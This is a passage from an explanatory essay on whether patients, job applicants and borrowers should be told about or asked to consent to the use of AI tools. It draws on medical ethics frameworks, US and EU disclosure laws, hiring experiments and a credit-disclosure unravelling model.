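The third objection is out of date, because people in the experiment with 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI. The second is much stronger. It also undermines Stein and colleagues' claim that patients' stated preference to know is the better argument for disclosure, unless there is some further reason to respect that preference. The fourth depends on AI performing better than the doctor for the patient in question. A patient whose condition was rare in the tool's training data could reasonably be wary of it.

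The last argument concerns autonomy. AI tools can have values built into them. Hatherley's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that prolonged life over those that preserved its quality. A patient may have the opposite priorities. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that the tool does no harm if the doctor knows its values and discusses the options properly. This seems right, but the patient still needs to hear that the recommendation puts length of life first, whether it came from software or a textbook. A doctor who doesn't know what the tool favours can't have that discussion, and telling the patient that AI was used wouldn't make up for it.

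### Asking patients to accept an unproven tool

Hatherley also worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid responsibility. If a faulty tool harmed Petra, the hospital might answer that she had known about the tool and agreed to its use.

Spector-Bagdady and London develop this objection by arguing that consent can't make it permissible to use a tool that a doctor has good reason to believe is faulty. Patients can't check whether software is accurate, or fix it if it isn't. They often have little choice either, because hospitals put many permissions into a long form that patients must accept to receive care there, which Spector-Bagdady and London call "front-door consent". A hospital must therefore establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before it considers asking patients for consent. It is useful only after that to separate choices that depend on a patient's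 values from matters that the hospital has to get right for everybody, such as sterilising an operating theatre.

If Cohen is right, the legal test has a problem, because the duty to disclose is strongest when the doctor has the least reason to trust the tool. In those cases, the patient's agreement also does the least to justify using it. Telling her about the tool is still better than deceiving her, but it would be better not to use it.

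Volunteers in clinical trials consent to unproven drugs, but a trial also has a protocol, an ethics committee and researchers whose job is to find out whether the drug works. A hospital that starts using an untested AI tool and only adds a paragraph to its consent form has the patient's signature but none of these safeguards.

### Mello, Char and Xu's framework

If an AI tool is good enough to use, a hospital still has to choose whether to tell patients nothing, notify them or ask for their consent. Mello, Char and Xu offer two questions to guide this choice, and Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* sets them out in a little more detail.

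1. **How great is the risk of physical harm?** The hospital considers the risk the tool poses, how likely its errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be. What counts is the risk that remains after a clinician has had the chance to catch mistakes.
2. **Can the patient do anything useful with the information?** She might be able to opt out, or to protect herself by behaving differently, for example by checking a message more carefully.

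The hospital should ask for consent if both the risk and the patient's power to act are high, and give notice if only one is high. If both are low, it doesn't need to notify or ask individual patients, but Mello, Char and Xu still want it to be open about its use of AI in general and to involve patients in overseeing it, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. When a hospital does tell patients about a tool, Mello wants it to explain what the tool does, roughly how it works, the clinician's role, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it and what choice the patient has.

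The table applies the two questions to four kinds of tool and to Petra's. Only the drafted message and the AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, are examples from Mello, Char and Xu.

| Tool | Risk after human checks | Can the patient act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, with nurses still screening patients | low | no | nothing at the bedside |
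| Sepsis alert that has replaced screening | high | hardly | notice |
| AI scribe | debatable | yes, by opting out | consent |
| Message that AI drafts and a clinician checks | low | yes, by querying it | notice |
| Chatbot that gives medical advice alone | high | yes, by asking a clinician instead | consent |
| Marks on Petra's scan | low, if the radiologist reads the whole image | no | nothing at the bedside |
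| Petra's urgency score | high, if nobody checks the queue | a little, by chasing the result | notice |

In a case that Mello invented for teaching, a tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if it predicts at least a 25% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sends no alert for one patient, Mr Park, whose normal readings are unusual because of his illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies. Nurses had screened every patient at the start of each shift until the hospital bought the tool, and they might have caught the error if they had continued. Telling Mr Park about the tool would probably not have saved him, because he could hardly monitor himself after an operation. So although the framework gives a different answer when the tool replaces screening, the useful response is to bring the screening back.

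It is hard to decide whether patients should be told about an AI scribe or asked. Mello, Char and Xu's article includes a sample consent text for one, and a patient can easily opt out because the doctor can take notes in the usual way. But the physical risk seems modest if the doctor checks the notes, in which case the framework's two questions alone would call only for notice. Stein and colleagues suggest a middle option called assent, in which the doctor asks for a yes or no but doesn't have to go through all the risks and alternatives. Their reasons for asking about scribes are that the software records private conversations and that its errors can stay in a patient's record and affect later care. These are better reasons than physical risk alone, so the framework's first question seems too narrow.

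Mello, Char and Xu limit their framework to tools with human oversight, so it was not designed for a chatbot that answers patients on its own. If it is applied anyway, the answer depends on what the chatbot does, because one that only explains where to park poses no medical risk. If a chatbot has been proven to make therapy for depression more effective, a patient who refuses it may be worse off, so Stein and colleagues would have the clinician discuss the risks of refusing it as well as those of accepting it.

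### Can hospitals apply it?

*Consent All the Way Down* objects that the framework depends on humans catching a tool's errors, even though Mello, Char and Xu acknowledge that automation bias and lack of time can prevent this. It also objects that they expect patients to check AI's work while arguing elsewhere that too much information overwhelms them. Finally, many hospitals may be unable to assess a tool's risk, and those that can't will be tempted to decide that patients needn't be told about it. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal approval process for AI.

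The objection about overwhelmed patients is weaker than the other two, since someone who could not absorb forty notices might still make good use of one. In Petra's case, the answer depends on whether the radiologist looks beyond the marks, and the hospital may never have checked. It could test this, for example by slipping in scans on which the tool is known to have missed something and counting how many of the misses the radiologists catch. Until it has such evidence, it has no good basis for calling the remaining risk low.

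### What the law requires

Some American states have stopped relying on the general law of consent. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 now requires clinicians to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review the records that AI generates (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*). A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care by the day that care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Even so, clinicians and patient advocates in Ulizio and colleagues' focus groups at Houston's main medical centre disagreed about telling patients.

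California's law, AB 3030, is narrower. It covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a provider creates with generative AI, and requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. Gerke and Simon note that it doesn't apply if a clinician has read and reviewed the message. The exemption encourages clinicians to check messages, but patients may not learn that AI wrote the first draft. UC San Diego Health tells them anyway, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Its notice says that part of the message was generated automatically and names the physician who edited it.

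In Texas, Petra would have a right to know about the tool that marked her scan. AB 3030 would not give her that right in California, because the tool didn't generate any messages to her. Neither state's disclosure law would require the hospital to ask for her consent.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, and the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. The medical regulator in Alberta, Canada, expects doctors to tell patients about any AI they use, including AI scribes, and to obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate" (CPSA's *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (2026)).

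### Recorded visits

A scribe raises a legal issue that Petra's tool does not, because recording a conversation without permission can be illegal. Some states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which patients had signed forms that let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. In California, outside companies that handled patients' communications have faced civil liability for intercepting data without consent. eMarketer reports allegations that some health systems used AI to transcribe visits without consent.

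*Hollern* is relevant to AI scribes because the patients had agreed to be recorded, but not to what the chiropractor did with the recordings. A hospital that asks permission to record a visit for its notes should not assume that it can also give the recording to a software company to train a model.

Most patients seem willing to accept AI scribes. In a study at an American academic medical centre, 74.8% said they were comfortable or very comfortable with their provider using one. Among other things, they cared how much detail they received when asked for consent (TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening*). Participants in research that Platt (2026) presented were also willing, but preferred to be asked or notified at each visit.

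Asking patients every time works only if they can say no. Gerke and Simon discuss an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and so refuses an AI scribe on the consent form. At the visit, an assistant says that most patients consent, and the doctor says he relies on the software and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and doesn't ask about the drugs. The form had promised that refusing would not interfere with care, but the assistant did not know how the visit could go ahead without the software.

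## Does notice of AI help job applicants and borrowers choose?

Anna's email mentioned "technology to help evaluate responses", and Ben's loan terms mentioned "automated systems, including AI". Neither of them could do much with these notices. People who are told about AI before a decision may still be able to do something different, while people who get an explanation afterwards can challenge the decision but can no longer choose how it was made. A useful notice therefore has to contain different information at each stage.

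| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Software will score a transcript of your answers for these qualities. A red score usually ends the application without anyone watching the recording. You can ask for a recruiter instead until Friday, and asking won't count against you. | Your answers scored low on these two qualities. Nobody watched the recording. This is how to ask someone to watch it. |
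| Ben | A model will set your rate from a year of bank transactions. It predicts how profitable you will be, as well as whether you will repay. We can use your credit file instead. | We offered 24% mainly because your income varied. We left out one large payment as a likely error. If it was genuine, send us the invoice and we will recalculate. |

The advance notices would be useful only if they were true. If Anna's employer can't offer a recruiter instead of the software, an accurate notice would give her only the choice between the software and not applying. The employer also can't promise that a person will decide her case, but it can tell her what happens to candidates at each score.

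### New York's advance notices

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to give applicants this kind of notice. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

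The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law relies on applicants to avoid biased tools and on employers to stop using tools with bad audit results.

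For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested whether applicants could find employers' audits and notices. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both.

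The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

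Like some of the employers the ICO contacted, Anna's employer wrongly believes that its recruiters make every decision, so it might well give the same answer. A law that lets employers classify their own decisions will miss many cases like hers.

The documents were not much help even when students found them. Some were in website footers and others were in lists of frequently asked questions, mixed in with privacy policies and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students identified as possible audits were audits. Only three of the notices mentioned the kinds of data the tool used, and none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8.

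Even a clear audit of the software would not let applicants compare it with a human recruiter. Suppose Anna learned that the software had an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. She might prefer a recruiter, but the recruiter's ratio could be 0.7, and no law requires the employer to measure it. *Null Compliance* therefore recommends that employers report on the alternative as well.

An applicant who asks for an alternative to AI screening may not get one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, and the notice tells people how to ask. But the employer can refuse unless some other law, such as disability law, obliges it to agree.

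Complaining has not worked well either. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144, so they depend on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which acts on complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

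### What applicants work out for themselves

Applicants often know that they are dealing with AI but not how it assesses them. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Experience and Adaptation in AI-mediated Hiring Systems*, analysed about 18,000 Reddit entries from 2023 to 2025 on AI-driven interviews and interviewed 17 people. Applicants complained that the criteria were unclear and that employers explained little. Many guessed how the software judged them, which often made them more anxious, and some looked for ways to get round it. Those who accepted the interviews mostly did so out of resignation rather than trust.

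People who post on forums such as "recruitinghell" are probably angrier than most applicants, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. But it suggests that advance notice has a use besides giving applicants a choice. If Anna knew that the software scored only her words, she could stop worrying about her lighting and facial expressions and spend the time preparing better answers. An employer might fear that candidates would use this information to game the score, but it could reduce that risk by naming the qualities it is looking for without publishing the scoring rules.

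Sakib and colleagues also tried giving people more control within the interview. They built an interview program and tested versions of it with 90 people. Letting people edit their answers improved their sense of autonomy and competence. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating. Such features could make Anna's interview better, but they wouldn't let her choose whether software scored it.

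Newer American laws are starting to specify what employers must tell applicants. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to tell the state's labour department whether AI or other technology contributed to a mass layoff, but their duty to tell applicants about AI begins only in October 2027. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) advises employers to name the tool, its purpose, the decision it affects, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses them. Anna would learn much more from such a notice than from her email, but not what a low score leads to or how to avoid the software. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about AI, but in June it withdrew the draft rules on what the notice must contain.

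### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender may obtain a loan applicant's credit report without separate written permission, although many lenders ask for it. If the lender refuses the applicant because of the report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report, what credit score it used and which factors most affected the score. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

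The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires the lender to explain its own decision. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result, and must either give the main reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach its minimum score.

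The reasons a lender gives can still tell the applicant little. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

Complex models make even short reasons harder to produce. In a simple points system like the one Pasquale describes, a borrower can see how many points she lost for each late payment. A machine-learning model may not give each fact a fixed value. Ten overdrawn days might matter a lot for a courier with an irregular income and very little for someone on a steady salary. Software can estimate how much each factor contributed, for example by changing one figure at a time and recalculating the score. But the estimate depends on whom the software compares the borrower with. When factors tend to occur together, such as overdrawn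 days and swings in income, different methods can also divide the effect between them differently. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, explain it honestly and give Ben different main reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in guidance in 2022 and 2023 that a lender may not use a model for decisions it can't explain with specific and accurate reasons. It also said the lender can't just pick the closest reason on a standard form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

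The duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The duty doesn't depend on guidance, which a regulator can withdraw much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The CFPB withdrew separate guidance on hiring scores in 2025, for example. President Trump's December 2025 order on AI policy is aimed at state AI laws and doesn't change the duty to give reasons.

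Ben might get no reasons under these rules, even in the United States. Regulation B doesn't treat a decision as adverse if the lender offers different terms from those the applicant asked for and the applicant accepts them. Ben could have been entitled to an explanation if he had turned down the loan at 24%, but he would probably lose that right by signing.

### What Europe counts as an explanation

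A dispute over a phone contract costing about €10 a month led the European Union's highest court to decide what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had reached its result. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but the company objected that providing this information would reveal trade secrets.

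In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the person's.

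The Court's suggestion would help Ben more than a typical American statement of reasons, which might cite "irregular income". That reason would be accurate but would hide the lender's mistake. If the lender told him that counting one large payment from a customer would have put him in the low risk band, he would see that the lender had ignored the payment, and he could send an invoice to prove the payment was real.

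Explanations of this kind have limits. Many changes could have improved Ben's result, so the lender could mention one he can't make, such as having held his bank account for five more years, and leave out the deleted payment. And he might not learn whether the model was predicting repayment or profit. An organisation might also deny that the right applies by saying that a human made the decision. British courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

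EU law also requires organisations to give information about the logic when they collect a person's data for such a decision. There is no result to explain at that stage, so they can only describe how the system works in general. The Court was concerned with what people need to contest a decision, and its standard suits that purpose much better than helping them choose beforehand.

### Are candidate scores consumer reports?

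Under the FCRA, an American employer that wants a background check on an applicant from an outside agency must tell her in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the agency's report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she has a chance to dispute mistakes. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is about whether the same rules apply when the outside firm supplies an AI score.

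Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job seekers in California, sued Eightfold in January 2026. The company's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's software rates each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert", using data including social media profiles, location and online activity. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue in Outten & Golden's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* that applicants had no way to know these reports existed, see them or correct them.

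Eightfold replies that it isn't a consumer reporting agency. In its motion to dismiss the case, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software that employers use, for their own internal purposes, to analyse information applicants have provided.

Whether the FCRA applies therefore depends largely on what the software does. The Act covers firms that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold gathers data from across the internet and sends employers a score, it looks a lot like a background-checking agency. If it only helps an employer sort the CVs it has received, it looks more like a supplier of office software. Even then, the plaintiffs may be able to argue that Eightfold "evaluates" information about applicants. The withdrawn CFPB guidance supported their view that hiring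 scores can be consumer reports, and a court could still reach that conclusion from the Act itself.

The case moved from a California state court to a federal one, and Eightfold filed its motion to dismiss in April 2026. In September, Epstein Becker Green still described the lawsuit as a test of whether the Act applies to such scores. The plaintiffs' account of the software has not been proven.

If the plaintiffs won, employers would have to get applicants' written authorisation, not just notify them. That would be close to decision consent, but the choice might not be free, since an employer can generally drop an applicant who won't authorise a background check. The pause before rejection could be more useful. If Anna saw a report that described her as having no teamwork experience, she could tell the recruiter, while he could still change his mind, that she had spent two years running a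 student society.

### When notice leaves a choice

American law requires one notice that reaches a borrower at about the right time. Under the FCRA's rules on risk-based pricing, a lender must generally tell a borrower before she signs if it is using her credit report to offer her materially worse terms than many of its other customers get. The lender can instead give all applicants their credit scores. A borrower can use this notice without understanding the model. She knows the price and that other people pay less, and she can check her report for errors or try another lender.

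These rules would not cover Ben, because they apply to personal loans and he is buying a van for his business. His lender also used bank transactions, which may not count as a credit report. But the lender could easily tell him the same thing on the page where it offers him 24%. That sentence would help him choose more than a long description of AI in the terms would, provided other lenders would consider him. If they all use similar models on the same transactions, it would mainly help him complain.

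Anna is less likely to have a choice, because she can't compare job offers before she gets any. Advance notice lets her choose only if a recruiter will assess her instead on request, or if she can find similar jobs whose employers don't use the software. Some applicants may drop out when they learn about the AI, but that is a choice only in a weak sense if they wanted the job. If Anna has neither option and still applies, notice helps her prepare and gives her grounds to complain later. It doesn't help her complain if she has no right to a review and the regulator never receives her call.

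Notice may also help people who never read it. One employer told the New York researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city to comply with the law. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. This effect is a good reason to require notices and audits even if few applicants use them. But an applicant who benefits this way has not consented to anything, and an employer shouldn't treat her silence after a notice as consent.

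## Can an applicant or borrower refuse without being penalised?

If Anna doesn't want software to score her interview, she can give up on the job, and Ben can close the lender's website. Anyone can refuse by leaving, but they lose the chance of the job or loan, so carrying on doesn't necessarily mean they agreed. Some organisations offer a better way to refuse, such as having a recruiter assess the interview instead of the software, or sharing a credit file instead of a year of bank transactions. That helps only if the employer or lender doesn't hold the choice against the applicant or borrower.

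### Leaving instead of agreeing

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested an interview very like Anna's on people applying for real jobs. In 2024 they advertised three technology jobs in the United States on behalf of an organisation, and 3,296 people applied. Every applicant received an email saying that she had passed the first stage and giving her a randomly assigned next step. A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The email invited a small group to a live interview on Zoom and the rest to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record their answers with no interviewer present. The asynchronous interview had five questions, with up to two minutes for each answer, and the email told applicants whether AI or the hiring team would assess them.

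| What the email asked for | People | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by people | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by AI | 643 | about 42% |
| Recorded video, assessed by people | 598 | about 39% |
| Recorded video, assessed by AI | 641 | about 36% |

Overall, 40% completed an asynchronous interview, 53% fewer than continued in the control group, which only had to click a link. About 68% completed a live interview, 20% fewer than in the control group. The live interview is the fairer comparison because clicking a link takes only a few seconds, and its completion rate was still 28 percentage points higher than the asynchronous interview's. The live group had only 94 people, so its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, but even 59% is well above 40%.

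Asking applicants for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Completion was 3 points lower among applicants told that AI would assess their recordings, which could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a drop of about 7 points, so AI scoring may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Some applicants may not have read the part of the email that mentioned AI.

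To find out why people left, Avery and colleagues showed one of the job advertisements to 606 people with suitable skills and asked them to imagine being invited to either a live or an asynchronous interview. Both groups expected to spend about the same time and effort. But people who imagined the asynchronous interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live one, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). Their general attitude to new technology did not clearly predict whether they would go through with the interview.

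A high drop-out rate is poor evidence that applicants object to AI. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many of the others were avoiding AI and how many didn't want to spend half an hour on one application.

In another field experiment, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, mentioning AI did drive people away. Among 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers than when told that a human would. Avery and colleagues may have got a different result because their applicants had already applied and passed a stage, so they had more to lose by leaving. Their applicants wanted technology jobs, but that doesn't explain the difference, because disclosure in the matching experiment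 had the strongest effect on people with a background in science or technology.

The matching experiment also included a group who were told nothing about who or what would match them, and they took part about as often as people who were promised a human. So an organisation may attract more applicants if it doesn't disclose that it uses AI. That gives employers a reason to be vague unless the law requires them to be specific.

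### Who leaves, and what they miss

Men and women were equally likely to click the link in the control group, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview. Avery and colleagues found no similar difference by race. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% of the control group continued, compared with 44% of those asked for a recording. Employers that ask for recordings are therefore probably losing committed applicants as well as half-hearted ones.

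Some of the people who left may have been avoiding a more accurate assessment than a recruiter's. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool both scored the completed interviews, with the tool using only the transcripts. A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, while the same difference in a recruiter's score corresponded to 3.9 points. (One passage in the paper gives the AI figure as 9.5.) Among applicants who had been unemployed, the figures for finding work were 7.9 points for the AI score and 1.2 for the recruiter's.

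The AI did have an advantage, but a small one. Its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and its lead over recruiters on the two measures of finding work fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Its lead was clearer for holding a senior post a year later, although that may partly reflect how senior people already were. Finding a job somewhere also doesn't show that a person would do this one well. And the applicants the tool favours may find work more easily partly because many large employers use it.

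The tool also rated women more highly than the recruiters did. Men made up 48% of the tool's top quarter of candidates and 63% of the recruiters' top quarter. Women were therefore more likely to abandon a process that, at least for those who stayed, scored them more favourably than recruiters did. They could hardly have known this, since an ordinary invitation would not include that information.

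### Choosing an interviewer

Employers learn more about what applicants want by giving them an alternative. The largest experiment to do so took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires customer service staff for American and European companies. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, which asks questions by phone and responds to the answers. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, and more of them started work and stayed. Those hired were no less productive.

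An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), also describes a group of 13,396 applications in which people could choose their interviewer. Of those who chose, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment office.

Applicants in this experiment chose only who would ask the questions. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the decision, and applicants knew this. So the 78% figure doesn't show that most people would accept what happened to Anna, whose red score ended her application. The figure also comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out.

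The two options weren't equally convenient either. An applicant could talk to the AI whenever she liked, including straight after receiving the invitation, but had to wait for a recruiter. If she didn't choose in time, the AI rang her, explained how it worked and asked which she preferred, so some people chose while already talking to it. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, lists the researchers' likely explanations for why applicants chose the AI, including convenience, a more standardised interview and a belief that AI is fairer or more objective. Among survey respondents, 77% of those who expected AI to help them at work had chosen it, compared with 65% of those who expected it to harm them.

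In this group, 22% chose a recruiter over the AI. Among the people whom the researchers assigned to the AI, with no other interviewer on offer, 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. Preferring a recruiter is milder than objecting to AI, but an employer that counted only the people who hung up would have missed most of those who wanted a recruiter.

Choosing the human recruiter may also have lowered an applicant's chance of an offer, though nobody intended this as a penalty. Recruiters made offers to 9.7% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those assigned to a human. If the same held for people who chose, asking for a human would have reduced an applicant's chance of an offer by about one percentage point. Applicants who care about getting the job would want to know that before choosing.

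### When the employer reads something into the choice

After the interview, applicants took tests of language and analytical skill. Those who had chosen the AI did slightly worse than those who had chosen a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skill, compared with 49.8. An employer that noticed this could start to treat the choice as a clue to ability.

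Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the same experiment to model what would happen next. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their results for three scenarios. The table shows who gains and who loses compared with a system in which applicants cannot choose their interviewer.

| | Employer | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores the choice | loses | gain | gain |
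| Employer uses it, but applicants don't know | gains a lot | gain | lose |
| Employer uses it, and applicants know | gains a little | gain a little | lose |

To help explain the weaker applicants' losses, suppose an employer makes an offer to anyone who scores at least 60 in an interview, and Anna would score 62 with the software and 57 with a recruiter. If the employer tosses a coin to decide who interviews her, she has an even chance of an offer. If it lets her choose and ignores her choice when deciding whether to hire her, she picks the software and gets the job. Other borderline applicants do the same, which is why the employer hires more people, some of them poor matches.

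Now suppose the employer has learned that people who choose the software score about four points higher than they would with a recruiter, so it subtracts four points from their scores. Anna's 62 becomes 58, and she gets no offer. If she knows about the deduction, she can ask for a recruiter instead, but then she scores 57. Either way she is worse off than she was with the coin toss. An applicant who would score 75 with the software and 70 with a recruiter passes in every case. In the full model, such applicants do slightly better than in this example, because the employer becomes better at identifying them.

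The employer subtracts the same four points from everyone who chose the software, including people who chose it only because they could do the interview that evening. Those people lose points because of what the employer infers from other applicants' choices.

These are predictions from a model, and the effect may be small in practice. The differences in test scores were small. When Jabarian and Henkel compared people who chose an interviewer with people who were assigned the same one, three of the four differences were no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other characteristics. An employer that already has every applicant's test results would gain little from a clue as weak as their choice of interviewer, though a careless employer might still give it too much weight.

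Employers do draw conclusions from workers' optional choices in other settings. On a large freelance platform, workers could offer clients a guarantee, which ought to have made them more attractive. *When "Signals" Boomerang* found that employers viewed workers who offered one less favourably, and that these workers did perform worse on average. The penalty was smaller for workers with strong reputations, who had other ways to show their quality.

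Anna also can't tell which choice will count against her. In the Philippines the weaker applicants tended to accept the AI, so an employer using that evidence would be suspicious of people who accepted it. Another employer might assume that anyone who avoids the software has something to hide. The fourth test for a genuine yes was that refusing should carry no penalty, but a penalty for accepting would distort the choice just as much.

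### Five borrowers and the price of silence

Whether someone prefers a human recruiter is only weak evidence of how well she will do the job. Bank transactions are much stronger evidence of whether a borrower will repay, so a lender has more reason to wonder why someone won't share them. This can lead to unravelling, in which voluntary disclosure becomes effectively compulsory because people read silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981.

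Suppose five borrowers have default risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The lender knows the five risks but not which borrower has which. A borrower can prove her risk by sharing her bank transactions, which costs her nothing. For simplicity, the lender adds nothing for profit. It charges a borrower who proves her risk a rate equal to that risk, and it charges those who stay silent a rate equal to their average risk.

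| Round | Silent borrowers | Rate for silence | Who now shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | the 2% and 4% borrowers |
| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | the 6% borrower |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% | the 8% borrower |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | nobody |

At first everyone pays 6%. The two safest borrowers can get a lower rate by proving that they are safe. Once they do, the average risk of those who stay silent rises to 8%, so the 6% borrower also saves money by sharing. The rate for staying silent then rises to 9%, and the 8% borrower shares too. Only the riskiest borrower is still silent, so the lender can work out who she is. Borrowers who can see where this leads will share at once.

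The result changes if each borrower would pay an extra 1.5 percentage points to keep her transactions private. Sharing then costs the 2% borrower the equivalent of 3.5% and the 4% borrower 5.5%. Both are below the 6% rate for silence, so they share, and that rate rises to 8%. Sharing now costs the 6% borrower 7.5%, so she shares too, and the rate for silence rises to 9%. But sharing would cost the 8% borrower 9.5%, so she and the 10% borrower stay silent and both pay 9%.

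The 6% borrower pays the same rate as when nobody shared, but she has given up her privacy. She chose freely and sensibly at every step, yet she would have preferred that nobody could share. The lender hasn't gained from this either, since the five rates still average 6%. In a real market there might be a benefit to set against her loss, because a lender with better information can avoid lending to people who are likely to default.

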